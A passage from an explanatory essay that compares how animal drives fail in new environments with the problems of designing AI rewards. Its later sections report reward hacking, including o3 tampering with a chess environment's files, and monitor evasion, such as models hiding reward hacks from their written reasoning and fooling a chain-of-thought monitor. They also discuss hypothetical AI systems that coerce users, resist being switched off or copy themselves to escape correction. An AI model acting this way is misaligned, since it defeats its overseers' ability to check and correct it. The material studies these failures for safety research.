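In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and coworkers tested a way around this in small grid worlds. They trained agents on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores a misplaced coin has high regret on that level, so training concentrates on such levels even if they are rare. This made the agents more likely to pursue the intended goal than ordinary training on randomly varied levels did, although the methods didn't always find the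 best policy. The training process must also be able to generate levels that separate the goal from its proxy, which it can't do if the designer never thought to let the coin move.

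## Which features of a drive preserved its function

String, bottles, asphalt and printed shells may each separate the cue an animal responds to from the function its response used to serve, so they test animals much as moving the coin tests a CoinRun agent.

The table compares the main cases. Many of the evaluator entries are inferences from the animals' behavior. "Correction" means that experience could fix a mistake while the animal or agent could still act differently.

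| Case | Trigger | Evaluator | What learning supplied | Correction within a lifetime | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats given their first paper strips | Material in a familiar cage | Unknown | The order of the steps | Yes | They built nests; pup survival not measured |
| Cichlids with printed shells | An object shaped like a shell | Perhaps a template, or how much shell still shows | Coordination | Yes, over about three nests | Kept, in aquariums |
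| Zebra finches with string | Breeding state, a mate, a site | Progress in building, then the fate of the brood | Which material to use, and how much | Yes, but sometimes in the wrong direction | Kept, in cages |
| Beavers beside a loudspeaker | Sound of running water | Perhaps silence | Unknown | Unknown | Lost, with no water to hold back |
| Storks with baler twine | Breeding | Perhaps length and softness | Unknown | No sign of it | Partly kept; some chicks die |
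| House finches with cigarette butts | Live ticks | Perhaps smell, or less biting | Unknown | Unknown | Fewer mites but genetic damage; net effect not measured |
| Hermit crabs in bottles | A hollow object, the smell of a dead crab | Perhaps the fit of the hollow | Nothing known | No, the crab dies | Lost |
| Jewel beetles on beer bottles | A shiny brown, dimpled surface | Probably the same features | Nothing known | None seen | Lost |
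| Mayflies on asphalt | Horizontally polarised light | Mainly the same light | Nothing known | No | Lost |
| Seabirds eating plastic | The smell of grazed algae | Smell, perhaps colour and texture | Unknown | Doubtful | Harm poorly measured |
| Rats short of salt | Low sodium | Expected salt, weighted by need | Which lever came before salt | Not needed | Kept, once they could drink salt |
| Chicks trained with a box | A conspicuous object | A liking for hens, plus the learned object | What to follow | Only after long exposure to a hen | Lost, since a box protects nothing |
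| Simulated agents with new moves | Start of a task | A built-in reward for where they ended up | Which moves to make | Yes | Kept |
| CoinRun agents | Start of a level | Reward for the coin, in training | Running to the end of the level | No, training had finished | Lost |

The function clearly survived in only four rows of the table: the cichlids, the zebra finches, the salt-deprived rats and the simulated agents with new moves. All four cases come from cages, aquariums or software, where nothing hunts the animals, while the crabs, beetles and mayflies were outdoors. Whether a case came from the laboratory or the wild may therefore explain part of the difference between success and failure.

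The last column is also the least certain, because few researchers measure survival and breeding together. Robertson and Hutto's *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (2006) reviewed 45 papers that reported an ecological trap or that others had cited as showing one. Only eight reasonably measured what the animals preferred, and only one estimated both adult survival and breeding success. Five met all the conditions for a trap. The three strongest concerned mayflies on asphalt, dragonflies that landed on crude oil and died, and songbirds called indigo buntings that preferred artificial forest edges, where they bred less successfully.

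With those weaknesses in mind, the table can still help to test six features that might preserve a drive's function:

- an evaluator that registers results instead of appearance
- a cue with a causal tie to the function
- several cues that must agree
- feedback that arrives in time
- a stop condition
- learning that can change the means without changing the goal

### Results and appearance

A finch can use any material that works if it judges string by how the nest is coming along, but a mayfly that judges a surface by its reflected light will accept any surface with the right reflection. The simulated agents with new moves are the clearest evidence that this difference between judging by results and judging by appearance matters, because only the effects of their moves changed.

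An evaluator that registers a real result can still lead to disaster if that result is not close to the drive's function. This happened to the simulated agents that learned from energy and stopped mating.

It is hard to tell from a finished structure what an animal's evaluator registers. In *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture*, Sugasawa and Pritchard describe two termite species that dig similar branching tunnels by following completely different rules. A sound nest built from a new material could likewise come from an evaluator or from a routine that happens to suit the material. One way to find out is to damage the nest and see whether the animal corrects it. The Templeton Foundation describes a project that would test whether zebra finches compensate for changes to a nest as if they were correcting departures from a standard.

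### Wasps that build in stages

Wasps are the usual example of animals that build by fixed routine. *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp* (Smith, 1978) describes an Australian species that nests in a hole in the ground and builds a mud funnel over the entrance. The funnel's stem rises about 3 cm, curves over and opens downwards into a bell. Its inside is so smooth that the parasitic wasps Smith saw trying to enter all fell out.

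The wasp builds the funnel in five stages, and the state of the funnel seems to trigger each one. The wasp begins to curve the stem when it reaches a certain height above the ground, and starts the bell when the opening is about 20 degrees from horizontal.

Smith tested this by altering funnels while the wasps were away collecting mud. When he broke funnels back to an earlier stage, the wasps rebuilt them, in one case seven times. He also twice buried most of a stem in soil, and the wasps kept adding to it until the funnel was within 4 mm of its original height above ground. A wasp that made a fixed number of movements would have stopped too soon.

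However, each measurement mattered only during its own stage. Smith raised the ground around four other funnels after their stems had begun to curve, and all four wasps kept building until the bell ran into the soil. He also made holes in the necks of four nearly finished funnels, too far from the rim for the wasps to reach and fill. After 10 minutes to 20 hours, each wasp began a second funnel on top of the first, starting from the hole.

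Smith took the double funnels as evidence that the wasps do not inherit an image of the finished nest, since a wasp guided by such an image should not build two bells. A hole in the ground normally prompts a wasp to build a stem, and a hole in the mud apparently did the same. The double funnel may still have kept parasites out, because a parasite heading for the hole would have met another slippery bell, but Smith did not report whether any got in.

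In *An Experimental Study of the Mechanisms of Nest Building in a Weaverbird*, Collias and Collias explained nest building in birds as a sequence in which each completed piece of work triggers the next. Smith's explanation follows theirs. Sugasawa and Pritchard, citing Walsh's study of masked weavers, think this kind of rule is common in insects but not in birds.

#### The digger wasp and the cricket

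The best-known story about a wasp's rigid behaviour is misleading. A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, then comes out to pull it in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that one wasp did this forty times. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later popularised the story as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

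Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence was mixed from the start. Fabre described a second colony whose wasps took the cricket straight into the burrow after a few trials. In 1985 Jane Brockmann reported a more systematic test, in which she moved the prey of 31 wasps up to 15 times each. Twelve wasps repeated the burrow visit all 15 times, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

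The wasps that never broke the pattern still pulled their prey in when Brockmann finally left it in the usual place. The repetition took time, but they did not lose the food for their young. Brockmann also thought the repetition was useful, because prey can easily jam in the tunnel when a wasp pulls it in backwards. So a routine that looks foolish in an experiment can still serve its function when nobody keeps moving the prey.

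### When to stop

The mud wasp has a useful way to tell when to stop building its stem, since it adds more mud if the ground rises and less if another wasp's stem is already there. A male jewel beetle trying to mate with a bottle may have no usable signal to stop, because the bottle can't mate with him or move away.

A stop condition can also end the work too early. If beavers take silence as a sign that a dam is sound, a quiet pipe can drain the pond without prompting repairs. The CoinRun agents finished levels easily, but without the coin. Stopping at the right point depends on measuring the right thing, so a stop condition adds little unless the evaluator is already good.

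### Cues with a causal tie to the function

A rat that tastes salt is normally tasting the sodium its body needs. A mayfly finds water by the polarised light it reflects, which is a less direct cue because other surfaces also polarise light.

Even a cue caused by what an animal needs to find can mislead it, because something else can produce the same cue. A loudspeaker can make the noise of a leak, and plastic can give off the smell of grazed algae. Mistakes are less likely when an animal senses the needed substance itself, as the rat does with sodium.

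Reliable cues have advantages while they last. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* describes an experiment in which female seed beetles searched for seeds that other beetles had not infested. Females with a reliable cue found these seeds faster than those with an unreliable cue or none, and improved more from one run to the next. Mayflies also had a reliable cue, but it stopped being reliable when people built roads beside their streams.

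### Cues that must agree

Beavers might start a new dam only where there is both noise and shallow water. This would explain why Żurowski found no dams at the noisy places along the Krutynia, which was already deep enough. If so, this requirement kept the beavers from building where a dam would have been useless.

Requiring several cues to agree helps less when one object supplies them all. A beer bottle had the colour, shine and bumps of a female beetle. *Comparative cognition for conservationists* points out that floating plastic often resembles prey in colour, shape and motion. A seabird that required all three cues would still swallow such plastic.

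An animal can also use several cues without requiring them to agree. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were there.

#### Spiders without gravity

When one cue is missing, orb-weaving spiders use another in its place. On Earth, the golden silk orb weaver puts the hub of its web near the top and waits there facing down, probably because spiders run faster downwards than upwards. *Spiders in space* (Zschokke, Countryman and Cushing, 2020) describes two young spiders of this species that spent about two months on the International Space Station in 2011, while two others lived in identical boxes on Earth. Lamps at one end of each box were on for 12 hours a day.

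The webs in space were more symmetrical on average than those on Earth. All the webs that the spiders began in the dark were fairly symmetrical, but some that they began with the lamps on had hubs closer to the light, much as hubs on Earth are closer to the top. The waiting spiders also tended to face away from the lamps, but faced in no particular direction once the lamps had been off for about an hour. On Earth, they faced down whether the lamps were on or off.

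Light therefore served as a substitute for gravity, and spiders did not need the two cues to agree. If they did, spiders in space could not have built webs, and spiders on Earth could not build them in the dark. Zschokke and colleagues suggest that a substitute is useful when a spider's gravity sensors fail, or when its body bends during building and disturbs them. If the use of light evolved for these ordinary problems, it would also have helped in weightlessness, which spiders never met during their evolution. The spiders might also have learned before launch that light comes from above.

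The substitute was imperfect, as webs built in space averaged 2.8 on a regularity scale from 0 to 8, while those on Earth averaged 5.6. The webs in space still worked well enough for one spider to return to Earth alive after 65 days and for the other to build 34 webs and moult three times. But both spiders lived with fruit flies in boxes 17 cm wide, where catching food was probably easy.

Only two spiders were in space, so the experiment cannot show how common this response is. On Earth, the lamps were also at the top of the boxes, so light and gravity never pointed in opposite directions. Putting the lamps underneath would show how a spider responds when the two cues conflict.

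An animal that can use one cue in place of another can still act when one is missing. Requiring two cues to agree protects an animal from a false cue, but the same arrangement may not protect against both problems. A spider that needed both light and gravity to build a web would be harder to mislead, but it would often be unable to build.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose an animal meets objects that all look right. A good one is worth 1 and a bad one costs 5. If a share *g* of them is good, and the animal accepts a share *a* of the good ones and *b* of the bad ones, its average gain per encounter is

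*g · a − 5 · (1 − g) · b*

An animal that accepts everything has *a* and *b* both equal to 1. Another animal makes a second check, which 90 per cent of good objects but only 10 per cent of bad ones pass.

| Rule | 95% of objects are good | 30% of objects are good |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | +0.70 | −3.20 |
| Accept only what passes the second check | +0.83 | −0.08 |

The check nearly eliminates the loss after the change, although refusing every object would eliminate it entirely. The check also lowers the share of good objects the animal needs to break even from 83 per cent to 36 per cent.

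If the new bad objects pass the check as often as good ones do, as plastic might if a seabird checked its colour after its smell, the result is −2.88 instead of −0.08. The check then rejects a tenth of all objects regardless of quality, so it reduces the loss by only a tenth. To reduce the loss further, it would have to test for something the new objects don't share with good ones, such as wetness when a surface looks like water.

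The example also suggests why an animal may lack a check it later needs. When 95 per cent of objects are good, the check adds 0.13 per encounter, and selection would not favour it if the time or energy it took outweighed that gain. When 99 per cent are good, accepting everything brings 0.94 and using the check brings 0.89, because the animal loses more by rejecting good objects than it gains by avoiding bad ones. A very safe past can therefore remove the check, leaving the animal without it when a sudden change makes it most useful.

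These numbers are invented, and real animals can learn. If a rat gets sick from a new food and avoids it afterwards, the food harms it once rather than at every meal.

### Feedback in time

Rats can connect sickness with something they ate hours earlier, and finches changed their preference for string after using only 100 pieces. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* uses frogs to show why an ability to learn may not help an animal escape a trap. Frogs often leave a pond after laying their eggs, so they can't learn that it dried up before the tadpoles matured.

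The same paper describes a subtler obstacle, which arises when an option's results have always varied but been good on average. An animal that then meets a run of bad results may treat it as ordinary bad luck and keep choosing the option. The feedback is prompt, but it is too similar to past results to change the animal's behaviour.

Prompt feedback can also make matters worse. Gannets, large seabirds, learn to follow fishing boats and eat the fish that crews throw away. The birds get this food at once and with little effort, but it is lower in quality and unsuitable for their chicks. Because the reward is immediate, they learn to keep following the boats.

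Nor is feedback always necessary, since the salt-deprived rats approached the lever before they had tasted salt in their new state.

### Changing the means without changing the goal

The cichlids learned to handle shells more skilfully, and the new agents in the simulation learned a new set of moves. Learning did not change what counted as success in either case. Keeping the goal separate from the method is useful whenever the old method stops working. The separation fails when learning turns the method into a goal, as it did for the agents that kept collecting useless keys.

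Keeping the goal fixed is not always better. A chick that could not learn a target would never become attached to a box, but it also couldn't single out its own mother. The simulated creatures that revised their inherited rewards also gave up a harmful behaviour. A fixed goal preserves the drive's function only if achieving the goal still has the same effect.

No single feature explains every row of the table. The strongest candidate is an evaluator that responds to a result close to the drive's function, combined with enough freedom to try other ways of achieving it. The gannets and the agents that learned from energy had plenty of freedom, but their evaluators rewarded the wrong result. An evaluator of results also needs those results to arrive in time, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit comes from the evaluator and how much from prompt feedback.

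### Populations that died out

The table can't show how often drives fail, because the cases are not a random sample. They favour striking failures, since researchers and passers-by notice a beetle courting a bottle but nobody reports the beetles that ignore one.

Extinction has the opposite effect through *survivorship bias*, the error that comes from studying only what has lasted. Suppose ten populations meet a new object and seven die out before a biologist visits. If the other three cope well, the biologist sees only successes, although the true success rate is 30 per cent.

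This could be a serious problem for research on traps. *When Good Animals Love Bad Habitats* explains that, in theory, a trap will drive a local population extinct in most circumstances. The modelling study *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) found that extinction is more likely when people degrade existing habitat than when they add a new kind of trap. Nearly all the failures in the table involve something people added, such as a road or a bottle. That may be because these objects are easy to see, but populations in degraded habitats may also have disappeared before anyone could study them.

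In the same model, populations had considerable scope to persist by evolving rapidly. A drive that seems to work under new conditions may therefore have changed after those conditions arose. For example, a biologist who studied red-bellied black snakes only in places with cane toads might conclude that the species had always been wary of the toads.

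## What follows for the design of AI rewards

Arguments about AI often appeal to evolution, but they use two different comparisons. One treats evolution as the training of an AI system and reproductive fitness as the training objective. The other treats an animal's innate drives as the reward function and what it learns during its life as the result of training.

| | Evolution as training | Drives as a reward function |
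|---|---|---|
| Training process | Natural selection over many generations | Learning within a lifetime |
| Objective | Reproductive fitness | Whatever the drives reward |
| Result | An animal with drives and an ability to learn | The animal's acquired desires and habits |
| Example of a mismatch | A rat that seeks salt but has no concept of descendants | A chick that follows a red box |

### Two readings of the salt experiment

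In the 2020 post about salt-deprived rats, Steven Byrnes wrote that the genome was in a sense trying to make rats seek salt when they ran short, and had succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that selection had favoured only reproductive success and had produced rats that had no concept of it, but had complicated machinery that makes certain imagined situations attractive. He argued that seeking salt looks like one simple goal to us because our own brains contain similar machinery.

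Byrnes answered that he expected programmers to write a powerful learning algorithm themselves, as they had for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, rather than imitate evolution by searching blindly for a whole mind. They would then need a second piece of code to steer that algorithm, and in supplying it they would play the role of the genes that wire up a rat's hypothalamus. The rat result is encouraging for them, because a fixed rule about sodium steered a learning brain correctly in a state it had never experienced.

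Both descriptions fit the rat. Current AI systems share something with each, because people choose the reward and the learning algorithm, but an automatic search sets almost everything else inside the system.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued against the first comparison in 2023. He said that evolution shaped how people learn and what their brains reward, but did not directly shape what any individual wants, so the gap between fitness and human desires is poor evidence about the gap between a reward function and what a system learns from it. Yudkowsky often used ice cream as an example, since our ancestors never ate it and many people love it. Pope replied that people love ice cream because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it, as reinforcement learning predicts. On this view, designers who don't want a system to love ice cream should not reward it for eating ice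 cream.

That advice works only if somebody can recognise when something earns reward without serving the reward's purpose, as ice cream does. An innate liking for sugar and fat rewards eating ice cream automatically, and a reward function will likewise reward anything that meets its conditions until a person notices and corrects the mistake.

The argument resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They repeated the first comparison, that humans were selected to eat energy-rich food but invented sweeteners with no energy in them. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that evolution never tried to produce animals that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas AI developers can try to build systems that pursue the intended goals there. They can test a system in many situations and change its training when it goes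 wrong. The CoinRun results support MacAskill's point, because moving the coin in even a few training levels helped a good deal, although this fix depended on someone thinking to move the coin.

The second comparison doesn't settle how worried to be. Pope and Byrnes both prefer it, but Pope is fairly optimistic, while Byrnes expects disaster unless someone finds a much better reward function. It is still the more useful comparison for designing rewards. In it, a drive's function corresponds to the designers' intention, so a beetle courting a bottle is an example of a faulty reward, and a chick following a box is one of a wrongly learned goal.

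### Rewards measured in the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) propose rewards that resemble the more successful animal evaluators. They criticise the usual practice of having a person rate an AI system's answer before anyone knows whether the answer works, because a system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Their *grounded rewards* measure consequences instead. Rather than asking an expert to judge a cake recipe, one could ask the person who ate the cake. A health assistant's rewards could depend on its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results.

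No single measurement would suit a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine measurements according to the user's goal. The system would optimise these measurements from day to day, while a slower process adjusted how they were combined to optimise the satisfaction that users reported.

Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a fitness assistant rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker could score well by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the system a reason to coerce or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

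Byrnes pictures the two-level version as a formula with perhaps a hundred measurements:

*reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀*

Each *s* is a measurement, such as heart rate or company profits, and user feedback adjusts the weights *w*. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently capable system would do something terrible under any choice of weights, so a clever way of choosing them wouldn't help.

He supports this with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that somebody writes down, but he doesn't prove it. Training a system while it is too weak to coerce anyone may not prevent coercion later. One could object that the young system would try something unpleasant, receive bad feedback and learn not to do it, so that by the time it could coerce its users it would no longer be motivated to. But during that early period, a system whose goal is satisfied users earns the same reward as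 one whose goal is reports of satisfaction. Training would do little to separate the two goals, as with the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

Silver said in a podcast, which Byrnes quotes, that human feedback could alert a system when it starts to cause distress, but that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. The proposal is better for making systems capable than for making them safe.

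### Punishment for getting caught

A more basic problem is that a reward function can respond only to what it detects. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost all reward functions in AI are behaviorist. He argues that such a function can penalize lying only when the lie is caught, and that a capable system will learn to avoid getting caught.

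Suppose that breaking a rule earns 1 point if nobody notices and costs 5 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is *p*, the average result is

*(1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p*

The system loses 4.4 points on average when detection is 90 per cent likely and gains 0.7 when it is 5 per cent likely. A system that can tell these situations apart will learn to follow the rule in the first and break it in the second. Raising the penalty to 50 would make the system lose points on average in the second situation as well, but no penalty helps where the chance of detection is zero.

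Byrnes thinks people often behave well when no one is watching because some human rewards also depend on thoughts. He uses spiders to explain how this could work. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is hiding behind the sofa. If spiders were unpleasant only when seen, a person could end the unpleasantness by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor links the belief to the sight and triggers a real unpleasant signal, even when the person's eyes are closed. A similar mechanism could make it unpleasant to believe that an absent friend is suffering. The salt-deprived rats may have used the same kind of predictor when they treated a metal lever as a sign of salt.

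Byrnes acknowledges that making rewards depend on thoughts is not enough by itself. Curiosity is such a reward, and he thinks it makes an AI system more dangerous. He also says that nobody yet understands human social rewards in enough detail to copy them.

### Correcting a desire too much or too little

A predictor like the one for spiders has to keep its settings when the thing it predicts is absent. Otherwise, a person who often thought about absent friends would gradually learn that those friends' suffering didn't matter. Byrnes suggests that the human predictor for other people learns only while people are present but still reacts to thoughts of them when they are absent.

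*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a wider dilemma that this is part of. An AI system needs to keep learning facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. But its designers could slow or stop the learning that changes its desires, which is the kind that happens when a person tries a new activity and enjoys it.

The longer a system learns, the more closely its desires fit its reward function, including any mistakes in the function. A system that began by wanting to help its users might come to want good ratings, however it got them. Stopping the learning early prevents this, but the system then keeps whatever it had learned by that point. A chick runs a similar risk when it imprints on the first suitable object.

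Machine-learning engineers often stop training early to keep a program from memorising random details in its data. This works when the program learns the general pattern first. Byrnes doubts that a system would learn good desires first. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the system to keep track of what people believe. The second is more closely tied to people getting annoyed, which the system can observe, so the system may learn it sooner.

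Even a good desire could cause trouble later if it refers to a vague concept. When people ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing", they consult their own reactions to it. Byrnes argues that a system without those reactions would have only its learned associations, which could support conflicting answers. A commenter replied that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, already reasons sensibly about unusual moral cases and that much of human morality comes from culture. Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply. He thinks language models cope with science-fiction scenarios because they have read a lot of science fiction, so those scenarios are less unfamiliar to them than they look.

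The disagreement is hard to test, because any scenario that a researcher can write down may resemble something in the training text.

### Robust drives as models for reward design

The features that seemed to help animals' drives keep their function have rough counterparts in AI.

#### Checking results

Mathematics provides some of the best evidence for rewarding results. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Here the measured result is almost the same as the intended one, since an argument that passes a sound checker is a proof.

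Outside mathematics, an AI system can often change the measurement of a result more easily than it can achieve the result. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models had to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won normally, but it tampered with the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted something similar in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

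An honest win was practically impossible, so these figures don't indicate how often the models would cheat in a game they could win. They do show that a reward for results can be as easy to cheat as one for appearances if the result is just an entry in a file. Unlike a mayfly that mistakes a road for a pond, a model in this position can alter what triggers its reward.

#### Independent checks

Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research in which an automatic monitor looked for cases where a model quit a set of software tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of cases, compared with 95 per cent for one that also read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

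A check can lose its independence once it becomes part of the reward. In another experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen 7B, on maths problems that were too hard for it. They deliberately counted any negative answer as correct, and had a monitor look for signs of cheating in the written reasoning. The reward depended on both the answer and the monitor's judgement. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still giving a negative answer. Adding another term to the reward reduced this behaviour.

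Including a monitor in the reward puts direct pressure on the model to fool it. The monitor could then fail in the same way as a seabird's colour check would if plastic changed colour whenever birds began to check it. Keeping the monitor out of the reward avoids this direct pressure, but indirect pressure may remain. Developers who retrain a model every time a monitor raises an alarm, and release it once the alarms stop, are partly selecting for models that don't set off the monitor.

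#### Updating the reward

Developers can also change a reward when they see what it produces. Byrnes gives the example of a boat in the video game *Coast Runners* that earned points by spinning in circles and collecting objects instead of finishing the race. Developers could reward progress along the course or remove the objects, then train it again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and expects it to work well for some time.

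In a 2025 comment, he predicted that AI companies would soon correct o3's dishonesty without needing new ideas. Later results from another company, Google, partly support this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Gemini 4 Argon rarely tried to game its grading during training and did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to. However, it still tried to game its grading in some cases, and any count of attempts includes only those that were detected.

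The loop depends on people noticing bad behaviour while they can still stop it. Byrnes argues that a system good enough at planning would treat the programmers' interference as one more obstacle. It might behave well until it could copy itself somewhere else, after which correcting its reward would be useless. Developers could also remove each warning sign without fixing its cause, and become more confident as the signs disappeared.

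Better measurement during training might help with the second problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring how much each training pressure makes a trait more or less common in a model. If it works well, developers could find out which pressure was producing dishonesty and change it, instead of penalising the dishonest answers they happened to find.

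#### Bounded rewards

Limiting a reward would remove the kind of attraction to extremes that gulls have to oversized eggs. But it would not deter mayflies from dry asphalt, which polarises no more light than water does. It would not solve the problem in the chess experiment either. The reward there is already limited, since a player can't win a game more than once, but a player can still get that win by cheating.

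Companies that train language models on human ratings more often limit how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. The ratings are reliable only for the kinds of answers people have seen, so training subtracts a penalty for straying too far from them. In the standard version, called a KL penalty, the best strategy changes the odds of a trick compared with an honest answer as follows:

*new odds = old odds × e^(Δr/β)*

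Here *Δr* is the extra reward that the trick earns, and *β* is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the untrained model uses a trick once in a million answers and the trick earns 1 extra point. The trained model would use it about 2 per cent of the time with *β* at 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time with *β* at 0.05. Capping the extra reward at half a point would bring the second figure back to about 2 per cent, so a bounded reward and a KL penalty can strengthen each other.

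These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that training finds the best strategy. They show how quickly the protection can fail when a company weakens the penalty to get more out of the reward.

A strong limit also discourages new strategies whether they are good or bad. Researchers at Google DeepMind have studied a method called MONA, which restricts a system's ability to pursue rewards over long stretches with strategies people don't understand. Byrnes notes that Silver and Sutton want AI systems to discover such strategies. He thinks MONA would limit a system too much but agrees with its purpose.

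#### Reading internal states

The salt-deprived rats succeeded because their innate circuitry had access to what the rest of the brain had learned to expect. Developers get similar access to a model by reading its chain of thought, which OpenAI found works far better than monitoring actions and answers alone. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor.

However, the written reasoning is an incomplete record. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News. A monitor that misses some cases can still be useful, but the absence of warning signs in the reasoning isn't good evidence that nothing went wrong.

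### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model for planning to cheat. The run had a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good grade without properly doing the task. The penalty was supposed to apply to the model's work, but the grader could also see its written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was a small one and did not contribute to any model that Google released. These are the changes from the beginning of training to the end:

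| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Words and phrases about hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Somebody who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working very well. The model could lower its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and it learned to write less about them. It need not have planned to deceive Google, since reinforcement learning makes penalised words rarer whatever the reason for writing them. Similarly, a quiet pipe laid through a beaver dam removes the noise while the water continues to drain.

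The 61 per cent fall in vocabulary exaggerates how much the model hid. If the number of hacks rose by 26 per cent, in line with the features associated with them, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, but mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the fall in vocabulary must then have come from something else, such as shorter discussions of each hack. Even so, a fourfold increase in unmentioned hacks would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the reasoning to find them.

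Google also did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Whether it also caused the increase in hacking is less clear, because models can discover more tricks as training continues. One small run also can't show how strong the effect would be in a large model.

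But the pattern agrees with earlier work. OpenAI had found that training a model not to think about reward hacking could improve its behaviour in the short run without stopping the hacking, and could lead the model to hide its intent. It advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models. Google cites its accidental run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

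Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep that reasoning informative. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, found that penalizing only the answers can also make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training rewards the two together. The paper proposes two remedies, which improved the trade-off without removing it.

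The problem could grow as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning and this control imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. The trend isn't uniform, however, and Cheng notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model.

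These results are awkward for Byrnes's idea of basing rewards on a system's thoughts. He argues that rewards based only on behaviour teach a system not to get caught, but a reward based on written reasoning taught Google's model much the same thing. A predictor that read a system's internal activity directly might be harder to fool than one that read its prose. The rat's predictor, though, also gets reliable feedback, because every taste of salt corrects its mistakes. A predictor of dishonesty would need examples of lies that nobody had caught, and designers have no similar signal to provide them.

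### Where the analogy breaks down

Animals usually come across flaws in their drives by accident. A male jewel beetle does not search for objects more attractive than a female, so its attraction to bottles does no harm where nobody discards them. If one strategy in 10,000 exploited a flaw in a particular reward function, an animal that tried 100 strategies in its life would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, but a training process that tried a million would find about 100. A capable system might also work out where the flaws are and go straight to them. A reward function therefore has to be much more accurate than a drive that worked well enough in nature.

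Language models differ from animals in a more encouraging way, because they start by learning to predict human writing. A model that learns to predict what a person would write can then write it, without any reward for imitation. Byrnes points out that this is unusual, since someone who sees people queuing for ice cream learns what they will get but doesn't necessarily want to join them. A language model can therefore pick up the habits of decent people, along with those of everyone else. Byrnes accepts that this makes kindness better evidence of good intentions in a language model than in a system trained mostly by reinforcement, but he adds that further reinforcement learning can weaken this advantage.

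Human text also helps with the addressing problem. Genes can't refer to honesty, but a developer can ask a language model in plain English whether an answer is honest and use its reply as a reward. This method has limits. In the Qwen experiment, the monitor was also a language model, and the model in training learned to fool it. Still, the method lets designers refer to a concept before they know how the system represents it.

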